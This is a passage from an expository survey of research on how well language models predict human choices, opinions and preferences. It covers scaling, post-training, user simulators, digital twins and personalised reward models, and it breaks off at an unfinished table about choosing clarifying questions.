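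Some of the error in predicting exam difficulty arises when models turn the information they have into estimates, since averaging and comparisons improve the results. But even the best direct estimates rank questions only moderately well, so models may lack much of the information they need. A developer can test for missing information by asking the model directly about the user. If the direct answer is right but the model's ordinary reply doesn't reflect it, a different prompt or a restricted input may be enough. If the direct answer is also wrong, the model probably needs better evidence about the user or training on what real users said and did.

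## Large studies of how model size and training affect the prediction of people

The tests with exams and role-playing characters each covered one kind of task, usually with no more than about 20 models. When a model does badly on such a test, it is hard to tell whether the cause is its size, its post-training or the task. Several research groups have made much larger comparisons, one with data from 208,021 people. These comparisons cover opinions and choices, which are closer than exam results to what people want, although choosing between two gambles is still very different from asking about a mole.

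### Expecting people to be too rational

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked five language models to predict how people would choose between two gambles. In an invented example, a person can have $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so the second option is worth $6. Someone who always follows expected value would take it, but many people would prefer the certain $5.

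Across 9,831 problems, people's real choices correlated with the expected-value rule at only 0.48. When GPT-4o used step-by-step reasoning, its predictions of those choices correlated with the rule at 0.94. The correlation was 0.57 for Llama 3 8B, the weakest model, and 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo, so more capable models tended to predict more rational choices. GPT-4o's own choices also followed the rule closely (0.90). It predicted that people would choose roughly as it did, which is consistent with projection.

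The stronger models still predicted people better than the weakest one. With reasoning, Llama 3 8B's predictions correlated with real choices at 0.46, and those of the two GPT-4 models at 0.61 and 0.64. Reasoning raised this correlation for all four models that Liu and colleagues tested with and without it. But it also increased the squared error for three of the four, because the models made all-or-nothing predictions. If 65% of people take a gamble, a model that predicts everyone will take it correctly identifies the more common choice but overestimates its share by 35 points. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o about monkeys instead of people, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what people did.

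People also expect one another to be too rational. In a second experiment, the models judged how strongly each of 47 choices between groups of sweets suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices correlated at 0.97 with a ranking by people, who had reasoned almost exactly as if the chooser were rational. A model that overestimates how rational people are can therefore seem accurate to a human judge who makes the same mistake.

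Later studies found a similar tendency in models' own decisions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested language models in experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The models erred in the same direction as people, but on average came closer to the best decision. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models are more rational than other models, and that they maximize expected gains unless told otherwise. This tendency makes a model's predictions about users worse only if the model bases them on its own choices, as GPT-4o seemed to do.

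### What improves with scale

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger models predict people better. It used two sets of models, all of them base models, so post-training couldn't affect the results. The first set contained 85 models of the same design, with 0.2 to 12 billion parameters, trained on the same collection of web text using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations (their "compute"). The second contained 35 models from seven families, with up to 70 billion parameters. These differ in many ways besides size but are more like the models people use.

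The models had three tasks:

- For the World Values Survey, they estimated how groups in 17 countries and regions had answered, given details such as age, education and religiosity.
- In Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text, they predicted each participant's next choice.
- For a study that has followed the same Americans since 1986, they predicted people's answers in 2019 from their earlier ones.

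Researchers usually describe such results with a scaling law:

log(error) ≈ α + β × log(compute)

The slope β is negative, so multiplying compute by a fixed amount cuts error by a fixed proportion. With a β of −0.1, ten times the compute would cut error by about 21%. In the 85 controlled models, error fell steadily on all three tasks as compute increased. Compute explained 97% of the variation in error for choices, 88% for the 2019 answers and 85% for opinions. So the base models that got worse at fitting reading times as they grew were not typical of how models predict people.

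Predictions can improve steadily but slowly as compute increases. The best of the larger models predicted 65% of the 2019 answers correctly, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that gaining five more percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much compute. In one of the easier experiments, a game in which people learn which option pays best, going from 72% to 90% would take about 40 times as much compute.

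For at least a third of the experiments, Ziems and colleagues don't expect scale alone to help. These include studies of risk aversion, one of which supplied the gambles in the 2024 experiment. Scale may not help there because a person's attitude to risk can change from one session to the next. Scale made no difference in a game where the payoffs of different options were linked, perhaps because people work out such links with shortcuts that models don't share. Several others in this group involved people with conditions such as amnesia or mental illness, who may be rare in the training text.

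Ziems and colleagues tested whether the models had seen too few of these tasks. They fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on the experiments, then looked again at five experiments where performance had scaled badly with model size. Larger models now did significantly better on only one of the five, although the same training produced clear gains from size on two experiments that had scaled well before.

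Scale also helped less with people who are under-represented in the training text. Among the 35 larger models, general ability explained 60% of the variation in how well they predicted Canadians' opinions, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. The relationship was stronger for places whose cities were mentioned more often in a sample of web text. Ziems and colleagues calculate that the error for Myanmar could approach zero with 83 times the compute. That seems optimistic, because the calculation extends a straight line down to zero, and an error that shrinks by a fixed proportion never gets there.

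Models that predicted Canadians well also tended to do well on tests of common sense, but their accuracy was less closely related to their scores on programming and multi-step reasoning. If developers concentrate on programming and reasoning, their models' predictions of people could improve more slowly than their other abilities, which would be a case of *lag*.

### The cost of post-training

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) studied how training after the base model stage affects a model's predictions of people. They built a successor to Psych-101 called Psych-201, which contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. Each record is the text of a whole session, including the instructions, what the participant saw and every response. In one experiment, people decide whether "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English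 words. A model reads the record up to a certain point and assigns a probability to each possible next response.

The score is the negative log-likelihood, averaged over all responses:

negative log-likelihood = −ln p(what the person did | the record so far)

This is surprisal again, applied to a person's response instead of the next word in a text, and lower is better. A model that gave the actual response a probability of 80% scores 0.22. At 50% it scores 0.69, and at 1% it scores 4.61, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. The best model, the base model Qwen2.5 72B, averaged 1.557, which is the score a model would get if it gave every actual response a probability of about 21%. Some experiments allow many possible responses, such as any word that comes to mind, so this is better than it sounds.

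Binz and colleagues compared base models from three families with post-trained models built from them, and the base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The average difference (Cohen's d) was 0.11 for instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests), 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training on images.

These effects are small. If both models' scores follow a normal curve, a d of 0.11 means that a random score from the post-trained model would be worse than a random score from the other model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. A person would be unlikely to notice this in a single conversation. The finding is convincing mainly because it recurs across model families, sizes and types of training.

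But instruction-tuned models seem to be falling further behind their own base models at predicting people. For Qwen models, the gap (d) was 0.02 in the second generation, 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in the third generation and 0.16 in version 3.5. Because the base models improved over the same period, the wider gap doesn't show that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones did.

Post-trained models tend to put nearly all their probability on one answer, which negative log-likelihood penalises heavily when people vary. Binz and colleagues found that this isn't the whole problem, because in experiments with a fixed set of options, the post-trained models' top answer also matched people's choices less often than the base models' did. The drop was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. They suggest that people reason with shortcuts, which a base model learns from text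 and which training for correct answers then overwrites.

### Training on what people did

Other kinds of post-training can make models better at predicting people. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that researchers fine-tuned on the human choices in Psych-101. On experiments it hadn't seen, it fitted people's choices better than its base model did, with a d of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. This gain is about twice the loss from reasoning training, though the estimate is less certain. Training on human moves likewise helped Maia predict how people play chess.

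Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, gave 14 smaller models the same kind of training. Size hardly affected how well the models predicted new participants in familiar experiments. Fine-tuning improved the score of a model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.731 to 0.528 (lower is better), which is like raising the probability it gave to each choice participants actually made from 48% to 59%. A fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters reached only 60%. The small model matched Centaur when trained with a method that let it change more.

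Size did matter for unfamiliar experiments. The eight most comparable fine-tuned models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 on these, and the largest in each family did best. Only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat an ordinary base model with 14 billion parameters. A developer could therefore use a small model to predict how people will respond in situations like those in its training data, but would need a larger one for new situations.

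Critics suspect that such models mostly copy patterns in a person's earlier choices and ignore what the experiment is about. In some tests, models kept most of their accuracy when they saw no instructions, or nothing except the earlier choices. Oh and Gobet therefore kept the earlier choices but replaced what the participant saw, and the feedback they got, with placeholders. This removed about 76% of what the models had learned and left them doing worse than chance. The models evidently use more than the earlier choices, though the result doesn't show that they reason as people do.

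### When post-training helps

Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every group of experiments, but other studies have found tasks where post-trained models do better. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 open base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions from games with several rounds. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value with each delay.

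| Setting | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| All games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Games with a single round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between gambles | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training teaches a model how people should behave. That predicts a single decision fairly well when the players have no history. After a few rounds, people start to retaliate, return favours and judge whether the other player is honest, and raters seldom reward a model for behaving that way. The post-trained models can't simply have lost general ability, because they do better on the other tasks. Textbooks are also full of single-round games, which may have helped the models predict those games.

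The people in these games played against language models without being told so. That could have affected how they played, but it doesn't obviously favour base models. The gap was also wider between larger models, which fits its growth across Qwen generations.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested 45 models on single questions from 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and personality tests. A model had to predict how a group's answers were distributed. Its score is roughly

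score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from the real answers / distance of an equal split from the real answers)

where distance is the share of answers that would have to move to make two distributions match. If 80% of people say yes and 20% say no, an equal split is off by 30 points. A model that predicts 62% and 38% is off by 18, so it scores 40. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8, and ten models did worse than an equal split. Larger models generally scored higher, but more reasoning made almost no difference. The models were better at predicting stated opinions than choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas.

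Instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed, but lowered them where people were most divided. For questions with two options, it helped when more than about 76% of people chose the same answer and hurt below that. Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning directly raised scores by 6.5 points, probably because the models followed instructions better, but also lowered them by 1.7 points by narrowing the range of answers they predicted.

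On these questions, the ordinary assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 16.6 and Centaur 8.5, although both beat the base model. Training on laboratory choices evidently doesn't make a model good at every kind of prediction about people. The comparison isn't quite even, however, because Hu and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages but used the probabilities of the answer options for base models. They had found that stated percentages work much better for instruction-tuned models. Part of those models' advantage may therefore come from how their predictions were obtained rather than from better knowledge of people.

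### Telling the model who the person is

Binz and colleagues tried to use persona prompting to turn predictions about people in general into predictions about individuals, but it made practically no difference to fit (d from −0.02 to 0.02). They added a short interview before each record, with details such as the participant's age, nationality, education and diagnosis. This didn't help even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

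These models could already see the participant's earlier responses in the session, which probably revealed more than the person's age would. Persona prompting might help more when a model has no other information about the person. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, gave eleven models profiles of survey respondents with up to 200 details each. The models predicted individuals more accurately as they received more details, but the gains shrank. In the three tasks where the researchers measured this, a fifth of the details held about half of the useful information, so choosing the right details mattered more than adding many.

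More accurate predictions about individuals sometimes came with less accurate predictions about the population. Suppose 70 out of 100 people support a policy, and a model without profiles guesses at random, saying "support" 70% of the time. It will predict about 58 people's views correctly, and its estimate of overall support will be close to 70%. If it instead predicts that everyone supports the policy, it will be correct for 70 people but will estimate overall support at 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure both kinds of accuracy.

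Describing a group can also make its answers harder to predict. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed and found that five leading models scored 1 to 5 points lower for specific groups than for the whole population. Scores fell by about 10 points for groups defined by how religious they were, but by about 1 point for men and women.

### A model's worth in respondents

None of these scores tells a developer how good the predictions are in practical terms. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measure a model's estimates of survey results by asking how many randomly chosen people would give equally accurate ones. If θₖ is the share of the population that would choose option k, then

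V = sum of θₖ(1 − θₖ) over all options

and a sample of n people has an expected squared error of V/n, added up over the options. If G is the model's own average squared error, its worth is

r = V/G

For a question that splits people 60% to 40%, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If a model is as accurate as a sample of 23 respondents, G is 0.48/23, or about 0.021. Half of G comes from each option, and the square root of that half is about 0.10, so the model is typically wrong by about 10 points. It might predict 70% or 50% when the true figure is 60%. A sample of 100 people would typically be wrong by about 5 points.

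Bang and colleagues tested 16 models on 961 questions from established surveys, and on 250 questions from polls that began in October and November 2026, after the models were trained. The table shows some of the results. The last column expresses each model's worth on the established surveys as a typical error on a 60–40 question.

| Model | Worth on older surveys | Worth on new polls | Typical error, in points |
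|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 6 | 7 | 20 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8 | 11 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 16 | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 35 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 | 49 | 10 |

Stronger models did better in both columns, so there is no sign that prediction gets worse as models become more capable. Guessing equal shares for every option was as accurate as surveying 4 respondents. Copying another population's answer to the same question was as accurate as surveying 10, which was better than any of the five small open models.

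By the same formula, the average guesses of American politicians on the seven policies in the 2014 survey would be worth roughly 8 respondents, which makes 23 look less poor. Individual politicians must have done worse, since averaging cancels some of their errors. This doesn't show that models predict public opinion better than politicians do, because the comparison covers only seven policies, and politicians are badly wrong about several of them.

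An average worth can hide large errors. Half of Claude Fable 5.2's total squared error came from the tenth of the questions it predicted worst. It was worth only 13 to 17 on the surveys covering Africa, Latin America and a wide range of countries, consistent with the weak results for Myanmar and Pakistan. On 21 questions from a famous American survey it was worth 345, probably because it had memorized some of the answers. Most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better, so their higher figures don't mean models predict new questions better than old ones.

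One of their tests comes closer to measuring what users want from an assistant. For 130 prompts, at least 26 people had each compared four possible replies, and twelve models predicted their preferences. A developer could learn about as much about which reply people would prefer from the weakest model's predictions as from asking 5 people, and from the best model's as from asking only 14.

### Shared errors and real answers

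If the 16 models made unrelated errors, together they would be worth 207 respondents. But the best possible combination of them was worth 25, hardly more than the best model alone. When Claude Fable 5.2 was off by more than five points, the second-best model was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. A developer therefore can't check one model's predictions about users against another's. Bang and colleagues think the models probably draw on much the same public text and miss the same things.

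Errors that recur can be useful if some real answers are available. If two errors have equal variance and correlation ρ, averaging two models' estimates for one question multiplies the precision (the inverse of the error variance) by 2/(1 + ρ). Alternatively, a developer can take one model's estimates for two related questions, find out the real answer to one, and correct the other estimate by the error found in the first. That multiplies the precision by 1/(2(1 − ρ)). When ρ is 0.8, a second model raises precision by only 11%, while the real answer makes it 2.5 times as high.

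On 246 questions from weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2 predicted the results as accurately as a sample of 31 respondents would. Combining it with twelve other models raised the equivalent sample to 33. When its prompt included the real results of three other questions from the same poll, the equivalent sample was 38, and with the results of half the poll's questions, it was about 50. Adding results from other pollsters in the same week barely helped.

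Adding the overall result to the prompt helped most with predictions for groups within the population, such as young people or Republicans. The model's predictions were as accurate as a survey of 27 group members without that result and 163 with it. Assuming that the group matched everyone else was as accurate as a survey of 15. The model alone apparently captured the differences between groups fairly well, but not the views of the population as a whole.

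Similarly, the computer experts gave better advice once they could see what their clients knew. A developer who wants to know how patients understand "benign" might do better by asking a few dozen patients some related questions and putting the answers in the prompt than by paying for another model. But Bang and colleagues tested only published percentages, and individuals may be harder to infer from one another.

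### Why both findings can be true

The strongest assistants give the best estimates of public opinion, but post-training makes models worse at predicting people's choices. These findings don't conflict, because they come from different tests.

Bang and colleagues compare assistants with one another, whereas Binz and colleagues compare each post-trained model with its own base model. In an invented example, three generations of base models predict 60%, 66% and 72% of choices correctly, and the assistants built from them predict 59%, 63% and 67%. Comparing the assistants with one another shows that each is better than the last, but comparing each assistant with its base model shows that post-training lowers accuracy by 1 point, then 3, then 5.

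Another difference is that survey estimates concern the share of a group that gives each answer, while Psych-201 tests predictions of what one person will do next, usually after a series of earlier choices. An assistant might estimate quite well how many patients would see a doctor within a week about a growing mole, but still be too hopeful about a woman who has already cancelled two appointments, because it expects her to do the sensible thing this time. The bargaining game results are consistent with this, since the post-trained models did better in the first round and much worse afterwards. But earlier choices can't be the whole explanation, because Binz and colleagues found some of the largest drops in predictive accuracy in experiments on language, where people's earlier responses should matter less.

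Finally, the studies measure predictions differently. For most of their models, Bang and colleagues asked for percentages, which lets an assistant use its knowledge of surveys and its ability to follow instructions. Binz and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to the response itself. An assistant could know that people are divided and say so when asked, yet put nearly all its probability on one response when it has to continue a record. That would be a form of *disuse*, and asking for percentages would partly repair it, though it wouldn't restore knowledge that post-training had removed.

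To find out which it is, researchers would have to test base models and the assistants built from them on the same people and questions, and measure both kinds of prediction. Shapira and colleagues did part of this. They gave both models in each pair identical prompts, and in games with several rounds the base model was still the better predictor about five times as often as the assistant. Outside researchers can't repeat the test on the strongest assistants because the developers haven't released the base models.

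## Predicting what one particular user wants

An assistant could predict public opinion perfectly and still misjudge the woman with the mole, because she may not be typical. It may have too little information about her, which greater ability cannot fix, or it may have the information and fail to use it.

### Models that play users

A user simulator is a model that plays a human user to test or train an assistant. Developers rely on simulators because studies with real people are slow and expensive. Most developers simply prompt an assistant to act as a user, so a simulator's realism indicates how well an assistant can predict what users will type.

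In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a base model with 8 billion parameters specifically to write a user's next message. They used 343,951 conversations between real people and ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o summarize what each person wanted. They gave the model this summary and the conversation so far as input. The model also learned when to stop, since people usually leave without comment once they have what they need.

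They tested this model, UserLM-8b, on conversations from a different collection and measured its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average surprisal (in natural logarithms). A model with a perplexity of 7 is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity on real users' messages |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, assistant | 20.8 |
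| Llama 3 8B, assistant | 36.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, base model | 40.9 |
| UserLM-1b | 10.3 |
| UserLM-8b | 7.4 |

The larger Llama assistant predicted users worse than the smaller one, but the larger UserLM did better than the smaller one. The base model also did badly without further training, perhaps because it hadn't been trained to handle the chat format. But it was a better starting point for training a user model than an assistant, which fits the earlier evidence that post-training makes models worse at predicting users.

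GPT-4o also had trouble staying in the role of the user. In one test, the user had asked a quiz question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o went back to acting as the assistant and offered an answer in 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b.

Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse simulators, but most of their tests compared two pairs of prompted models. A larger comparison doesn't support so strong a claim. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. Their realism index, from 0 to 100, combines how users wrote, how often the agent succeeded and how users rated it. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best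 simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Others included Gemini 2.0 Flash (74.7), GPT-5.1 (73.5), GPT-4o (71.2) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (66.0). More capable GPT models tended to be more realistic, but capability made no reliable difference in other model families.

UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues think it is too weak to follow complicated role instructions. Learning how people write to ChatGPT had not prepared it to play a customer who needs to change a particular flight.

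The prompted simulators were too cooperative. Short messages made up 1% of GPT-4o's messages and 29% of people's, while polite messages made up 49% of GPT-4o's and 15% of people's. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once. The agent succeeded on 64% of tasks with people but on up to 78% with simulators, so a developer who tests only with simulators will probably overestimate how well an assistant performs with real users.

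Better prompts may not make simulated users behave like real ones. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search assistant averaged 37.5 words per message, while real users averaged 12.8. Asking the model for terse messages, or showing it real ones, changed such averages, but a classifier could still easily tell simulated sessions from real ones. Editing the model's weights closed the gap. But training doesn't always work. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap on coding and writing tasks for 22 general models and two trained simulators. Combining simulators with different habits came closer to the range of real users' behavior than using one alone.

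Information about the particular user can help. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, collected 909 conversations in which people got help with a maths problem or a document and then rated the assistant. When GPT-4o played these users knowing little more than their task, the ratings assistants received in the simulated conversations correlated with people's ratings at 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. When GPT-4o was also given profiles of how each user behaved and, for documents, what they wanted, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

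But GPT-4o had extracted each profile from the conversation it then imitated, and a developer has no such conversation for a new user. The correlations also compare averages for 27 groups of conversations, but individuals' ratings varied widely. Among pairs of people who chose the same writing topic and got the same assistant, 42% rated it more than a point apart on a ten-point scale.

### Training an assistant with a simulated user

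A simulator's realism matters most if it affects real users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, each with a different simulator, and compared them with the original. AI judges compared how the assistants replied to real requests, and 283 people tried three of the assistants on writing tasks.

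| Simulator used in training | Win rate over the original, AI judges | Win rate over the original, people |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, 14B | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Prompted with a persona, 14B | 61.3% | – |
| Prompted with a persona, newer 14B | 60.0% | – |
| Prompted with a persona, newer 32B | 63.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on users' messages, 7B | 67.9% | – |
| Fine-tuned on users' messages, 14B | 68.4% | 58.1% |
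| Fine-tuned on users' messages, 32B | 75.0% | – |

People could hardly tell the assistant trained with the prompted simulator from the original. They preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator to both, choosing it over the other trained assistant 57.3% of the time. Using a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a significant gain, but using a larger prompted one did not. Suh and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn users' habits more accurately when fine-tuned, but only write more fluently when prompted, without becoming more like users. Similarly, in chess, larger networks predicted players better once researchers trained them on human moves.

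### Digital twins

A digital twin has to answer as one real person would, using a record of what that person has said, whereas a simulator only has to resemble some plausible user.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI simulations of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours on their life and opinions, and the participants also filled in surveys. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used these records to predict the participants' answers to 150 core questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The participants answered the questions again two weeks later.

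| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best twins closed about two thirds of the gap in accuracy between giving everyone the most common answer and retesting the person. Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency, which here gives 92%, but this is less informative because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%. Demographics added almost nothing, as with the personas in the large studies.

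A twin can score higher than the retest, though. Someone who would say yes to a question 90% of the time will match her own earlier answer only 82% of the time, but a twin that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time.

The twins were no better at predicting participants' choices in economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, than simply predicting the average choice for everyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average, while participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues attribute the twins' poor predictions to choices that were too rational, an error that GPT-4o also made when it predicted choices between gambles.

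### How much of a person a profile captures

Twins have done worse on another collection, Twin-2K-500, in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) puts these twins' accuracy at about 0.72, or 0.88 relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers when retested. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 new studies that Tianyi Peng and colleagues ran on the twins and their human counterparts. But in those studies, the twins were only slightly more accurate than a generic chatbot persona, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

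Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how both results can be true. They divide a person's answer into four parts:

answer = average answer + general tendency + specific leaning + noise

Suppose patients rate "Tell me about every risk, however small" at 50 out of 100 on average, and the woman rates it 80. Of the 30-point difference, 5 points might come from her tendency to rate everything higher than other people do, 20 from how much more she cares about this question in particular, and 5 from answering higher than usual that day. A twin that predicts 50 for everyone can look accurate if most people are near 50, but it contains no information about her.

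Ahn and colleagues used the questions that people answered twice to divide the variation around the average answers into noise (38.8%), general tendencies (6.4%) and specific leanings (54.8%). The twins explained only 5.3% of this variation. Other people's average answer predicted a person's answer more accurately than the model did in all four datasets.

The twins fell short partly because they didn't use all the information they had. A simple regression on the same records explained 15.4% of the variation. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the regression also learned from other people's answers to each question, which the twins didn't see. But the records evidently contained more than the model got out of them. Most of the remaining predictable variation may not have been in the records. People's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58% of their specific leanings, while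 the twins captured about 10%.

More capable models didn't help. In Peng's studies, GPT-4.1 with full profiles explained 4.4% of the variation, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models explained between 2.2% and 3.4%. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's answers made its predictions vary almost as much as real answers do, but the predictions matched each person's own answers less closely.

Ahn and colleagues seem to contradict Park's study, where the twins clearly beat guessing the most common answer. The questions probably explain much of the difference. Ahn and colleagues found that twins captured far more of people's specific leanings on policy questions than on other subjects, and the General Social Survey questions in Park's study are largely about attitudes. Park's interviews also contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten.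 A profile helps when it covers something close to the question. Two hours of conversation about the woman's work and politics might reveal little about how many risks she wants to hear.

### When a user's preferences change

An assistant that has talked with someone for months has a better record of their preferences than any questionnaire, but part of that record will be out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when a preference has changed. Each model read six months of conversations with a simulated user and chose which of five replies would suit the user now. If a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies fitted the old preference. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but doesn't say so.

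The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing, which was possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the conversations. Li and colleagues emphasize that every model favoured outdated preferences, but the effect was small. Old preferences accounted for 29% of wrong choices, compared with 25% expected by chance, and accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. The models mostly had trouble working out what the user wanted, whether or not it had changed.

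Two newer models answered 200 of the questions about changed preferences. Gemini 4 Argon got 63.5% right and GPT-6 Astra 28.5%, which suggests that general ability doesn't predict this skill well. Neither did better when it saw only the relevant conversations, so finding them wasn't the problem. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy by 11 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 22, which still left GPT-6 Astra right only about half the time.

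Memory systems that search for relevant passages lowered accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52% with the full history to about 42% with the selected passages. A search for how someone likes to discuss ideas is unlikely to return a conversation about her promotion, even if the promotion changed that preference.

People seem able to make these inferences. When shown the old preference and what the user said about the event, a majority of three people chose the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases, though they had far less to read than the models. But events in real life change preferences less reliably than those in the benchmark. Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people before and after events they had planned, and only 17.5% of the events substantially changed several of the preferences that people thought they might affect. An assistant told about a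 promotion should therefore usually keep its old estimate of what the user wants, or ask.

### Learning one person's taste

Developers can also build a prediction of each user's preferences into training. A reward model scores replies, and developers usually train it on pairs of replies that people have compared, assuming that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is a reply's score. An ordinary reward model gives a reply the same score for everyone. If 60% of users prefer a short answer and 40% a detailed one, it can be right about at most 60% of them. A personalised reward model also takes information about the user, so the same reply can get different scores for different people.

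Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, trained such a model in three stages:

1. OpenAI's o3 reads a user's past choices and stated preferences, describes the user, lists weighted criteria and scores new replies. The smaller model learns to imitate these analyses, after the researchers have filtered them.
2. The model writes its own analyses from a few past choices. It earns 1 point for giving the higher score to the reply the user really chose, and up to half a point for criteria that match the user's explicit preferences.
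3. The researchers gradually add more difficult pairs.

The finished model can make a prediction by averaging several analyses of the same user with scores based on similar users. The table shows how often different models identified the reply a user preferred in two sets of reply pairs, which earlier researchers chose because individual taste mattered.

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
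| Llama 3.1 8B, without training or user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| o3 | 64.5% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary reward model, 8B | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, 8B | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 70B | 73.4% | 66.2% |
| P-GenRM, 8B, with averaging | 75.9% | 68.1% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On PRISM, the ordinary reward model did 13 points better than guessing with no information about the user, and P-GenRM added two more points, or five with averaging. As with the twins, most of the gain over guessing comes from predicting what people in general like. Using only similar users' scores in place of the person's own cut accuracy to 66.9% and 57.7%, below the ordinary reward model. A small model with the right training again did better than a much more capable one without it.

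If a user always prefers to hear "That looks harmless", even a perfect model of her taste will rank that reply highest, whether or not it is good for her.

### Patients who can't say what they want

Some patients can no longer state their wishes, so someone else has to predict them. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from what similar people say they would want. An AI system could also draw on the patient's own messages. Its predictions would have to match those of relatives, who were right 68% of the time, and of doctors, who often misjudge even how much say a patient wants.

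But the system might beat the relatives without using any information about the patient, by always predicting the most common wish. In a fair test, researchers would therefore ask the system, relatives and doctors the same questions about patients who can still answer for themselves, and compare all three with that simple rule. They would also ask the patients again later, since wishes change. Judging by the twins, the system would do best for patients who had already talked about illness and treatment.

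### Choosing what to ask

The woman with the mole can still answer questions, so the chatbot needs to decide whether to ask one, and which. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that she is deciding whether to see a doctor and a 40% chance that she only wants to calm down enough to sleep. Its uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) = 0.97 bits

A question's expected information gain is this figure minus the average entropy that remains after she answers. The chatbot can ask one of two questions, and the chances of a yes are invented.

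| Question | Yes, if she is deciding | Yes, if she wants to sleep | Information gain | Right about her aim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
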